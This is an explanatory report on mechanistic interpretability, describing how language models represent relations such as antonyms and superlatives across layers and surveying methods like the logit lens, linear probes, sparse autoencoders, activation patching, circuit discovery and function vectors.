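# How Language Models Represent Opposites, Superlatives and Other Relations in Their Middle Layers

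## Relations, layers and hidden states in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Many of its predictions depend on a *relation*, a mapping from one word or thing to another, such as from a word to its opposite, an adjective to its superlative, or a country to its capital. After "The opposite of small is", a good model ranks "big" or "large" first, although neither word is in the prompt. The model learns this through training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the predictions improve, and not from rules written by programmers. Researchers therefore have to work out how the network gets its answers. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, often uses relations between single words as a test case because the prompts are short and people mostly agree on the right answer.

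These networks are *transformers*, which stack many layers of the same design. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, Llama-2-7b has 32 and GPT-3 has 96. Much of the research on relations is about which layers hold the information that the task is to give an opposite, which ones produce "big" from "small", and which ones select the output word.

### From a prompt to a score for every token

A language model first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is", which has five tokens if every word counts as one, as does "The opposite of small is". Some words are split into several tokens. Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, gives the example of "patrolling", which becomes "pat" and "rolling", and notes that models seem to gather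 the meaning of such a word at its last token. Researchers usually look there for "the vector for" a word.

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers called its *embedding*. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* describes the embeddings as a lookup table, with one learned vector for each of about 50,000 tokens. The table returns the same vector for "small" in every sentence, so anything specific to this prompt has to come from the layers.

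The model has one vector for each of the five positions, and every layer adds something to each vector. The running total at a position is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. A *hidden state* is the value of the residual stream at one position after one layer. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

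Two kinds of component do the adding. *Attention heads* read from other positions and add a vector to the current one. The *feed-forward layer* (papers also call it the MLP or FFN) transforms each position's vector on its own. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) writes the update for Llama 3.1 in essentially this form:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j} + \mathrm{FFN}_{\ell}$$

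The new state is the old state plus the attention outputs and the feed-forward output. Here $\ell$ is the layer number and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th head. In the fuller version given by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the heads add their outputs first and the feed-forward layer takes the result as input, so it can use information added within the same layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the short formula also leaves out some operations, mainly layer normalization, which rescales the state before each component receives it.

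After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at "is" by a final matrix, the *unembedding*, to get one score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 12 for "big", 11 for "large" and 9 for "small", their probabilities would be about 71%, 26% and 3.5%.

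Since the final state is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from the rescaling. Ferrando and colleagues write it with one term for every head, one for every feed-forward layer and one for the original embedding. A researcher can therefore calculate how much a particular head in a particular layer added to the score of "big". This captures only direct contributions, so a head that passes information to a later feed-forward layer may be indispensable even if it adds almost nothing to that score itself. The model as a whole is still not linear, because later layers pass the sum through nonlinear steps, and doubling a vector's length need not double its effect.

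### Where a head reads and what it writes

In the example prompt, "opposite" is at position 2, "small" is at position 4, and the model makes its prediction at position 5. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, so only attention heads can move information about the two words to position 5. A head can move information to a position only from that position and earlier ones.

Each head has two parts. The *QK circuit* (query-key) decides where to read. It compares the vector at the current position, $x_i$, with the vector at each available position, $x_j$, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1:

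$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $d_h$ is the size of the head, often 64 or 128 dimensions. The *OV circuit* (output-value) decides what to write. It multiplies the vectors by a second matrix, and the head adds their weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$ to the stream.

A head at "is" might put weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.75 and 0.05 on the five tokens, so that it reads mostly from "small". If $W_{OV}$ roughly preserves meaning, the head copies the word and raises the score of "small". If $W_{OV}$ instead maps the vector for "small" to a direction that favours "big", the head itself performs the relation. The attention weights can be the same in both cases, so studying relations requires examining $W_{OV}$ as well as the attention pattern.

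Elhage and colleagues justify the split with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every head's attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, each head is a linear function of its input vectors. They studied models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, and in a one-layer model they found that 10 of 12 heads mostly copied. Their description of a single head also applies to large models, but the finding about copying may not.

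The feed-forward layer consists of units called neurons. Each neuron measures how well the current state matches its input pattern, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds its output vector to the state in proportion to the function's output. A neuron whose pattern combines "the task is opposites" with "the word is small" could move the state towards "big", but only once attention heads have brought both facts to the same position.

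### A relation as a function of its operand

A relation can be written as a function and the word it applies to as its *operand*, as in opposite(small) = big or superlative(tall) = tallest. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) uses this notation for capitals, with get_capital(Poland) = Warsaw. The notation is an idealization for opposites because a word can have more than one. Both "big" and "large" are acceptable opposites of "small", and the opposite of "light" is "dark" or "heavy" depending on the context. Experimenters usually fix one target per word and count any other answer as an error, so their accuracy figures can understate how often a model gives an acceptable answer.

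A prompt can name the relation, as in "The opposite of small is", or show examples of it, as in "hot → cold, tall → short, small →". Inferring the task from such examples, with no change to the model's weights, is called *in-context learning*. In the usual set-up, described in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, the prompt contains several input-output pairs that illustrate one mapping, followed by a query input without its output. The model succeeds if its next token matches the first token of the missing answer.

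One early explanation of in-context learning relied on *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Copying alone cannot produce "big" when "big" is not in the prompt. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports Yin and Steinhardt's newer argument that a different set of heads is mainly responsible for in-context learning when a prompt gives a few examples. Researchers sum the outputs of these heads to form *function vectors*, which make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream.

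With either sort of prompt, the model must identify the relation, apply it to the operand, and choose a token that expresses the result. Errors show that these three tasks differ. A model that completes the example prompt with "tiny" has used the wrong relation. "Short" suggests that it used the right relation but applied it poorly, and "grande" in the middle of an English sentence would have the right meaning in the wrong language. But the architecture doesn't assign these tasks to separate layers. One head could do two of them at once, or many layers could each do a little of all three.

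Word order also matters. In "The opposite of small is", "small" comes after "opposite", so a model can start to apply the relation at "small", before it reaches "is". In "Small is the opposite of", "small" comes first, and the model has no access to the relation at that position.

### Word arithmetic before transformers

The idea that a relation might be a simple operation on vectors is older than the transformer. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained networks that gave every word a single fixed vector, and showed that for many relations the difference between the vectors of two related words is nearly constant. The famous example is king − man + woman ≈ queen.

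Two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Let the first number stand for royalty and the second for femaleness, with invented values:

| Word | Royalty | Femaleness |
|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 1 |
| woman | 1 | 4 |
| king | 6 | 1.5 |
| queen | 6.2 | 4.3 |

The step from "man" to "woman" is (1 − 1, 4 − 1) = (0, 3). Adding that step to "king" gives (6, 4.5). No word is exactly at that point, but "queen" is about 0.3 away, while "king" is 3 away and "woman" about 5. Real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions and no labelled axes, and Mikolov and colleagues compared angles rather than distances, but the arithmetic is the same. It also works for superlatives, where biggest − big + small is close to "smallest".

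On a test set of 14 relations, the one of the two designs that did better on semantic questions (capitals, currencies, family words) answered 55% of them correctly, along with 59% of the grammatical questions. The scoring was strict in counting synonyms as mistakes, but lenient in excluding the question's own words as possible answers. The "opposite" category contained pairs like "ethical" and "unethical", which differ by a prefix, rather than pairs like "small" and "big". Opposites are difficult for the method in any case, because a step that leads from "big" to "small" leads further away from "big" when applied to "small".

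Transformers have some of this structure too. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* took the average difference between the embeddings of countries and their capitals in one language model and found that it explained 18.58% of the variance for countries left out of the average. A random vector explained 0.25%, while true word arithmetic would be expected to explain close to 100%, according to the puzzle. Word arithmetic works better on hidden states than the 18.58% figure suggests. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) put words into Llama-2-7b after a neutral phrase such as "She travelled to", took the hidden state at the last token, and tested sums like Athens − Greece + China. With raw hidden states, the nearest word was correct 47% of the time. When they first multiplied the states by the summed OV matrices of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings,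 accuracy rose to 80%.

Those numbers come from the best of the model's 32 layers for each task, and the search covered only the words in that task, which is much easier than picking from a whole vocabulary. For comparatives and superlatives, selecting particular heads gave no advantage over summing all of them. More importantly, the experiment shows that a researcher can do arithmetic on the hidden states, but not that the model does anything similar when it answers a prompt.

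### Two senses of "superlative"

The word "superlative" covers two different tasks. One is to form the superlative of an adjective, such as tallest from tall, best from good, or most expensive from expensive. The answer depends only on the adjective. Mikolov and colleagues test this task in their superlative questions, with pairs like easy and easiest.

The other task is to pick the extreme member of a set, as in "the tallest building in the city". Pyatkin, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Superlatives in Context*, analyse such phrases as a comparison set $C$, a property $p$ that every member has to some degree, and a target, the member with the highest or lowest value:

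$$t = \arg\max_{e \in C}\, p(e)$$

with a minimum in place of the maximum for words like "smallest". The set is often unstated. If Tom went fishing with friends and caught the largest fish, the comparison covers the fish that this group caught that day, and a reader has to gather that from the previous sentence. About 42% of the more than 3,000 superlatives they annotated had some implicit element of this sort.

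A model could form the word "tallest" correctly without being able to identify the tallest building. Evidence that a simple vector operation produces the word form is therefore not evidence of how a model compares heights.

### The claim about middle layers

This report examines the claim that a model's middle layers, roughly those between one third and two thirds of its depth, represent the relation in an abstract form, and that later layers turn the result into a particular word. A representation is abstract if it stays much the same when the operand, the wording or the language changes.

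*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that on mathematical and symbolic tasks, outer layers mainly preserve and route features of the input, while middle layers form representations of the rule. Removing selected middle-layer components reduced accuracy much more than removing components elsewhere or at random. This shows that the middle layers matter, but not that they hold the rule. More direct evidence is that when two prompts used the same rule with entirely different vocabularies, their hidden states aligned more closely in the middle layers than in other layers.

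*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) gives an example with an actual antonym. Asked in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 大 ("big"). At intermediate layers, the researchers found vectors for the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When they replaced the English vectors with those for "long" and "longer", the output changed to 长 ("long"). So the model had a version of the answer that was not yet tied to Chinese, and later layers used it. This supports the second half of the claim better than the first, because the researchers swapped the result of the relation, not the relation itself. The example is also a single prompt, and the layers where they found such abstract content run from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, well beyond the middle third.

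Other work points to higher layers. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) borrowed a measure from work on recordings of the human hippocampus to look for an abstract representation of context, the closest thing in that task to a relation. The link between this representation and successful inference was strongest in the higher layers and weak or inconsistent in the lower and middle ones. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since the upper third of a model overlaps with most of the later part of Anthropic's band. But the result counts against the simple claim that abstraction peaks halfway through the model and then gives way to word choice.

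Opposites allow a more direct test, because a researcher can change the relation, the operand and the output language one at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces opposites. Such a test requires finding out what a hidden state contains and whether the model uses it, mainly through probing, activation patching and the logit lens.

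## Methods for finding where a relation is represented

Researchers can look for where a model represents "opposite" by reading its hidden states during a normal run, or by changing those states and checking how the answer changes. Reading takes little compute, but a vector can hold information that never affects the output. Changing a state tests for an effect directly, though it takes many more runs and has its own pitfalls. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of these tools, recommends the methods that need little compute for generating hypotheses and the causal ones for firmer claims about mechanisms.

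### Reading a hidden state

The *logit lens* treats a state from the middle of the model as if it were the final one. A researcher takes the state at "is" after, say, layer 16 of 32, applies the model's last normalization and its unembedding matrix, and looks at which tokens score highest. For a model whose normalization step is called RMSNorm, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this as

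$$u(z^{\ell}) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(z^{\ell})\,W_U$$

where $z^{\ell}$ is the state after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Repeating the calculation after every layer shows the depth at which "cold" overtakes "hot". The formula also works on the output of a single component, and then gives roughly that component's direct contribution to a token's logit.

The lens needs no training, but it can only show content that lines up with the output direction of some token. A middle layer may well store "the task is opposites" in another form. The survey warns that the method gets less faithful in intermediate layers for this sort of reason, so an uninformative reading at layer 10 doesn't mean that the relation is absent. (The Jacobian lens, a newer variant, tries to correct for what later layers do to the state.)

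A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input. The researcher collects states for many prompts with known labels, fits one set of weights per label, and tests the probe on words it has not seen. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, did this for antonyms, synonyms, more general terms (dog → animal) and more specific ones (dog → beagle), with 1,000 word pairs each and 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put the pairs into neutral sentences like "The word A relates to B" and trained a probe at every layer to classify them into these five groups, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, the probes correctly classified antonyms 91% of the time on average across layers, and 98% at the best layer. They did worst on more general terms (66% on average, 75% at the best layer) and synonyms (72% and 74%).

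Diera and Scherp conclude that the signal for relations is concentrated in the middle layers, but they locate it by averaging the layer numbers, weighted by the probe's accuracy at each layer. This average would fall exactly in the middle if the probe did equally well at every layer. For antonyms, the accuracy is fairly even across layers, and the uncertainty about the best layer is large. Also, because both words appear in the sentence, the probe shows that the model's states distinguish antonym pairs from other pairs, not that the model can produce "cold" when given "hot".

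Probes find only what the researcher has labels for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) looks for features without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a hidden state $x$ from a much larger set of units, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$f = g\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and the two offsets $b$ are learned, $g$ is usually a function that turns negative values into zero, and $f$ lists how active each feature is. A decoder then turns $f$ back into an approximation of $x$. The researcher reads the texts that activate a feature most, gives the feature a label such as "requests for an opposite", and can test the label by switching the feature off or on.

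An SAE's approximation leaves an error that no feature explains, one concept can split across several features, and a feature can absorb part of another's role. SAEs may be unnecessary for some purposes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found that about 200 ordinary feed-forward neurons accounted for the behaviour almost completely. Using SAE features did not make the set smaller. Attribution graphs, the method used to find the antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, use a related kind of learned feature.

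### Changing a hidden state

In *ablation*, the crudest intervention, a researcher replaces a component's output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over many prompts (mean ablation) and checks whether the model still answers "cold". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer mean ablation because zero has no special meaning inside the network. If the model stops answering "cold", the component mattered, but the result doesn't show why. The component may have carried the relation, the word "hot", or just the fact that the text is in English.

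*Activation patching* narrows this down with two prompts that differ in one respect. Take "The opposite of hot is" as the clean prompt and "The synonym of hot is" as the corrupted one, and count each word as one token so that the positions line up. The operand is the same in both, and only the relation differs. The researcher then:

1. runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the output of every attention head,
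2. runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the probabilities,
3. runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one head's output at "is" with the saved clean version,
4. repeats step 3 for each head.

With invented numbers, the results for one head might look like this. The last row is the same swap in the opposite direction.

| Run (invented numbers) | P("cold") | P("warm") | Logit difference |
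|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.80 | 0.04 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0.05 | 0.50 | −2.3 |
| Corrupted prompt, head's clean output inserted | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| Clean prompt, head's corrupted output inserted | 0.72 | 0.06 | 2.5 |

Swapping in the one head raises the probability of "cold" from 0.05 to 0.45. The logit difference is the logit of "cold" minus that of "warm". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it over probability, which can miss components that push against the right answer. They scale it so that 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run:

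$$\frac{1.1 - (-2.3)}{3.0 - (-2.3)} \approx 0.64$$

The head restores about 64% of the gap.

The pair of prompts determines what this experiment can find. If the corrupted prompt were "The opposite of big is", the experiment would trace the operand rather than the relation, and if it were a French translation, the experiment would trace the language. The experiment can't detect components that do the same thing in both runs, such as any that signal that a single adjective should follow.

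### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour, and *sufficient* if inserting it produces the behaviour. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define both by patching. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ the logit difference on the clean prompt when component $M$ has the output it would have on the corrupted one. Then

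$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a'))$$
$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

The natural indirect effect (NIE) measures necessity and the pure indirect effect (PIE) measures sufficiency. In the table, the PIE is 1.1 − (−2.3) = 3.4 and the NIE is 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the head is nearly sufficient but mostly unnecessary. This would happen if a second head also carried "opposite", since either head would then be enough by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate.

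In the reverse case, an AND gate, the head that carries the relation is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the corrupted prompt is "The synonym of big is", which changes both the relation and the operand. Inserting the clean relation into that run would at best produce "small", because the operand is still "big". But if the relation were removed from the clean run, the model would no longer answer "cold".

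Diera and Scherp found something like the first pattern when they edited SAE features. They could easily strengthen the signal for a more general term, but it was hard to suppress. The signal for a more specific term responded to both strengthening and suppression.

Sufficiency tests can also be misleading about depth. A layer 25 component's activation from a clean run already depends on clean inputs from layers 1 to 24. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that inserting it can restore the answer even if the important computation happened in an earlier layer.

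### From single components to circuits

*Path patching* sends a component's changed output to only one chosen receiver, rather than to everything downstream as ordinary patching does. Researchers can use it to tell whether an attention head raises the score of "cold" directly or passes the relation "opposite" to a feed-forward layer that then produces "cold".

Much of the evidence on these tools comes from indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda patched each head in turn and measured the effect by logit difference, they detected only one of the three. They concluded that finding the whole mechanism requires both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

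A *circuit* is the set of components, and connections between them, that produces a behaviour. *Automated circuit discovery* uses a program to search for it. The best-known algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output (*IBCircuit*, 2026). According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), it removes a connection if the model's score stays within a set tolerance without it. The remaining connections form the circuit. Testing every connection directly is hard to scale because each test requires a run of the model, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 and about a million in larger models.

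*Attribution patching* replaces these runs with an estimate. It multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted outputs by the slope of the score with respect to that output:

$$s_H = \big(h(\text{clean}) - h(\text{corrupted})\big)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H}$$

Here $h$ is the output of component $H$ and $\ell$ is the score, usually a logit difference. One backward pass gives the slope of $\ell$ with respect to every component's output. The version of this method for connections between components is called edge attribution patching (EAP). The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, so it is poor where the network's response is nonlinear. To reduce this error, a variant called EAP-IG averages the slope at several points between the two prompts.

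Other methods learn a mask, which assigns each component a number that sets how much of its normal output to keep. Training adjusts these numbers to preserve the behaviour while keeping as few components as possible.

### How these methods can mislead

A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Diera and Scherp's probes recognized antonyms well above chance in the two smaller models they tested, the 6-layer Pythia-70M and the 12-layer GPT-2. But editing the SAE features with the largest probe weights had weak or unstable effects even on the probe's own classifications. Diera and Scherp didn't measure the models' output, so their experiment can't show whether the models use the information.

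*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that could leave such unused information behind. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between the two contributions averages about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. A lens, probe or SAE at a single layer may therefore pick up something that the next layer mostly removes. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the model, which includes the middle layers. The researchers measured it on general text, not on relations. It doesn't occur in GPT-2, which many older studies used.

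Interventions can also put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Some early patching studies corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing those words with similar ones. For factual recall in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak in the feed-forward layers around layer 16. With word replacement the peak was barely visible, and across their settings it was two to five times lower. In GPT-2 Small, noise made a useful head in the first layer look harmful. The head normally detects a repeated name, and the noise had largely destroyed its attention pattern. They call their evidence for this explanation tentative. Whatever the cause, a peak in the middle layers that depends on the type of corruption is weak evidence of where anything is stored.

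Later components may compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues ablated single layers in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, by replacing their outputs with outputs from other prompts. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after attention layer 18 was ablated. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. Together these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit for ablations in the middle layers. Ablating a layer that adds 2 to the logit of "cold" might thus lower that logit by only 0.6.

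Compensation by backup heads can reverse a ranking of components by necessity. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured necessity in GPT-2 Small, the name movers scored 0.14, while the backup heads that take over when the name movers fail scored 0.74. Holding downstream components at their normal values during the test prevented the compensation, and the scores changed to 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backup heads. However, when the researchers held everything fixed in their automated search, the resulting circuits got worse on GPT-2 and Llama.

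Ablating a group of heads can hide strong effects even when no other heads compensate, because effects within the group can cancel out. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) reports an example in the 24-layer Pythia-410M. Removing heads that supported the right answer on a rule-learning task lowered the model's preference for that answer by 0.25, and removing a group that opposed the answer raised that preference by 0.29. Removing both groups together barely changed it. The opposing group supported correct answers on an antonym task, so a head's role on one task may not carry over to another.

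Locating information doesn't reliably predict where an edit will work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used patching to find where the 28-layer GPT-J stored each of 652 facts. They then rewrote the facts by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer at a time. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between the patching effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and including the patching result raised this by 0.1 percentage points.

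Edits worked at least 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, so there was often little variation in success to explain. The result still held with other editing methods and measures. It also suggests caution about inferring where a relation is represented from where an edit works. If adding a vector at layer 10 makes a model produce opposites, the later layers can use that vector, but the model may not normally represent the relation at layer 10.

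### How the circuit-finding methods compare

The main common test is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, on four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. A method ranks the model's components, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%, while giving all the others their outputs from a corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the model's logit difference that survives:

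$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything patched. Two scores summarize $f$ over all circuit sizes. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best.

In the original comparison, one form of EAP-IG did best on average. Exact patching of every connection sometimes scored lower than EAP-IG, which only approximates it. On indirect object identification, exact patching had a CPR of 2.30 against 1.85 for EAP-IG in GPT-2, but 1.21 against 1.63 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples because it takes so much computation, and that testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov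 and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging several methods gave the best CPR in a later open competition, and that discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples gave especially good CMD.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, then took first place by training a mask on all circuit sizes at once. Their average CPR was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. The paper lists this as a flaw of CPR. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the method with their own, JuntaLearner, on twelve combinations of model and task. By CMD, which penalizes overshooting, JuntaLearner won by 9.1 to 1.0 (the sum of 1 − CMD). So the best method for finding components that help the answer may be bad for explaining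 how the intact model behaves.

The ranking also depends on the size of the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits with equal numbers of connections in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, circuits from EAP-IG kept 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while those from the older and slower ACDC kept 79–99%.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a hidden state, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. The best method, distributed alignment search, learns directions in the state using a hypothesis about the algorithm. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the values along these directions between prompts changed the answer as predicted 88% of the time, averaged over layers. The rate was 85% for selected raw dimensions of the state and 74% for SAE features.

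None of these tasks requires an opposite or a superlative. The closest is a set of questions about the country, continent and language of a city. A circuit found using one kind of prompt may also not apply well to another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* found that a circuit found using only indirect-object prompts had a faithfulness of 0.14 on completing sequences, and a circuit found using only sequences scored −0.15 on indirect objects. A circuit found using an equal mix of both scored 0.46 on sequences and 0.84 on indirect objects. Similarly, a researcher who searches for an antonym circuit using only "The opposite of X is" could find one that fails on "hot → cold, tall → short, small →".

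## Attention heads that carry the requested relation

In the prompt "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", no word names the relation. The model makes its prediction at the last colon, which starts with the same embedding as the other two. Only attention heads move information between positions, so they must carry the relation from the examples to that colon. In several models, a small share of the heads carries much of this information. The sum of their outputs, called the function vector, can make a model give opposites even when the prompt contains no examples.

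### From head outputs to a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first ran a rough test on GPT-J, which has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each. They averaged the hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added this average at layer 12 while the model processed a single word with no examples. GPT-J gave the right opposite 24.3% of the time. The average therefore contains something about the task, but also whatever else the prompts share, such as their format. To separate the two, they examined each head separately.

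They first recorded what each head normally writes at the last token during a task. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, they averaged the output over 100 prompts for task $t$, each with ten correct examples:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Every prompt ends with a different operand, so averaging across prompts should largely remove whatever is specific to "good" or "tall", leaving what the prompts share, including the relation.

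Next they made prompts that hide the relation by shuffling the outputs among the examples, as in "hot: slow, tall: cold, fast: short, good:". The format and the kinds of words stay the same, but the pairs no longer illustrate anything. They ran the model on such a prompt $\tilde{p}$, overwrote the output of one head with its average from the correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose. This is the head's *causal indirect effect*:

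$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. If the probability of "bad" is 0.30 on the shuffled prompt and 0.35 with one head's output replaced, that head has a causal indirect effect of 0.05. The *average indirect effect* is the mean of this quantity over $N$ tasks with $M$ shuffled prompts each, where $\tilde{p}_{t,m}$ is the $m$-th shuffled prompt for task $t$:

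$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}_{t,m})$$

For GPT-J they used 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. With 448 heads to test, that makes about 200,000 patched runs. They kept the ten heads with the highest scores as the set $\mathcal{A}$ and added up the average outputs of these heads for one task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

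This sum is the function vector for task $t$. The ten heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. The heads therefore carry whichever relation the examples illustrate, not just antonymy.

Nine of the ten heads are in layers 8 to 15 of 28, and one is in layer 24. Each has little effect alone. The strongest has an average indirect effect of about 0.053, and the maximum in the 80-layer Llama 2 70B is about 0.037. At the last token, the ten heads read mainly from the example outputs, such as "cold" and "slow". Induction heads would do the same, but only three of the ten behaved clearly like induction heads when Todd and colleagues tested them on random repeated tokens. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head across Pythia and GPT-2 models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) and concluded that they are distinct but correlated.

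The procedure tests whether heads are sufficient, so it doesn't show that the model needs any of them. Because it measures probability, it can also miss heads that push against the right answer.

### What the vector does to a prompt without examples

Todd and colleagues assembled over 40 tasks and focused on six: antonyms, capitalization, capitals of countries, English-to-French translation, past tense and plurals. They added each task's vector to the residual stream at the last token, in a single layer about a third of the way through the model.

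| Model | Heads in the sum | Layer of insertion | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 9 of 28 | 5.5% → 57.5% | 39.1% → 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 of 2,816 | 15 of 44 | 6.7% → 57.1% | 32.5% → 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 of 5,120 | 26 of 80 | 8.2% → 83.8% | 52.3% → 96.5% |

The figures are averages over the six tasks and cover only words that the model gets right when it sees ten proper examples. So 57.5% means the vector recovers a bit more than half of what the examples achieve. Including the other words made little difference. Adding the average hidden state instead of the function vector gave only 9.5% in GPT-J, so choosing the heads clearly helps. On 34 further tasks without examples, function vectors reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

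Scores varied widely across the six tasks in the average. For GPT-J, the capitals vector scored 83.2%, the antonym vector 48.2% and the past-tense vector 19.7%. The antonym data contain 2,398 pairs, with only one accepted answer per word.

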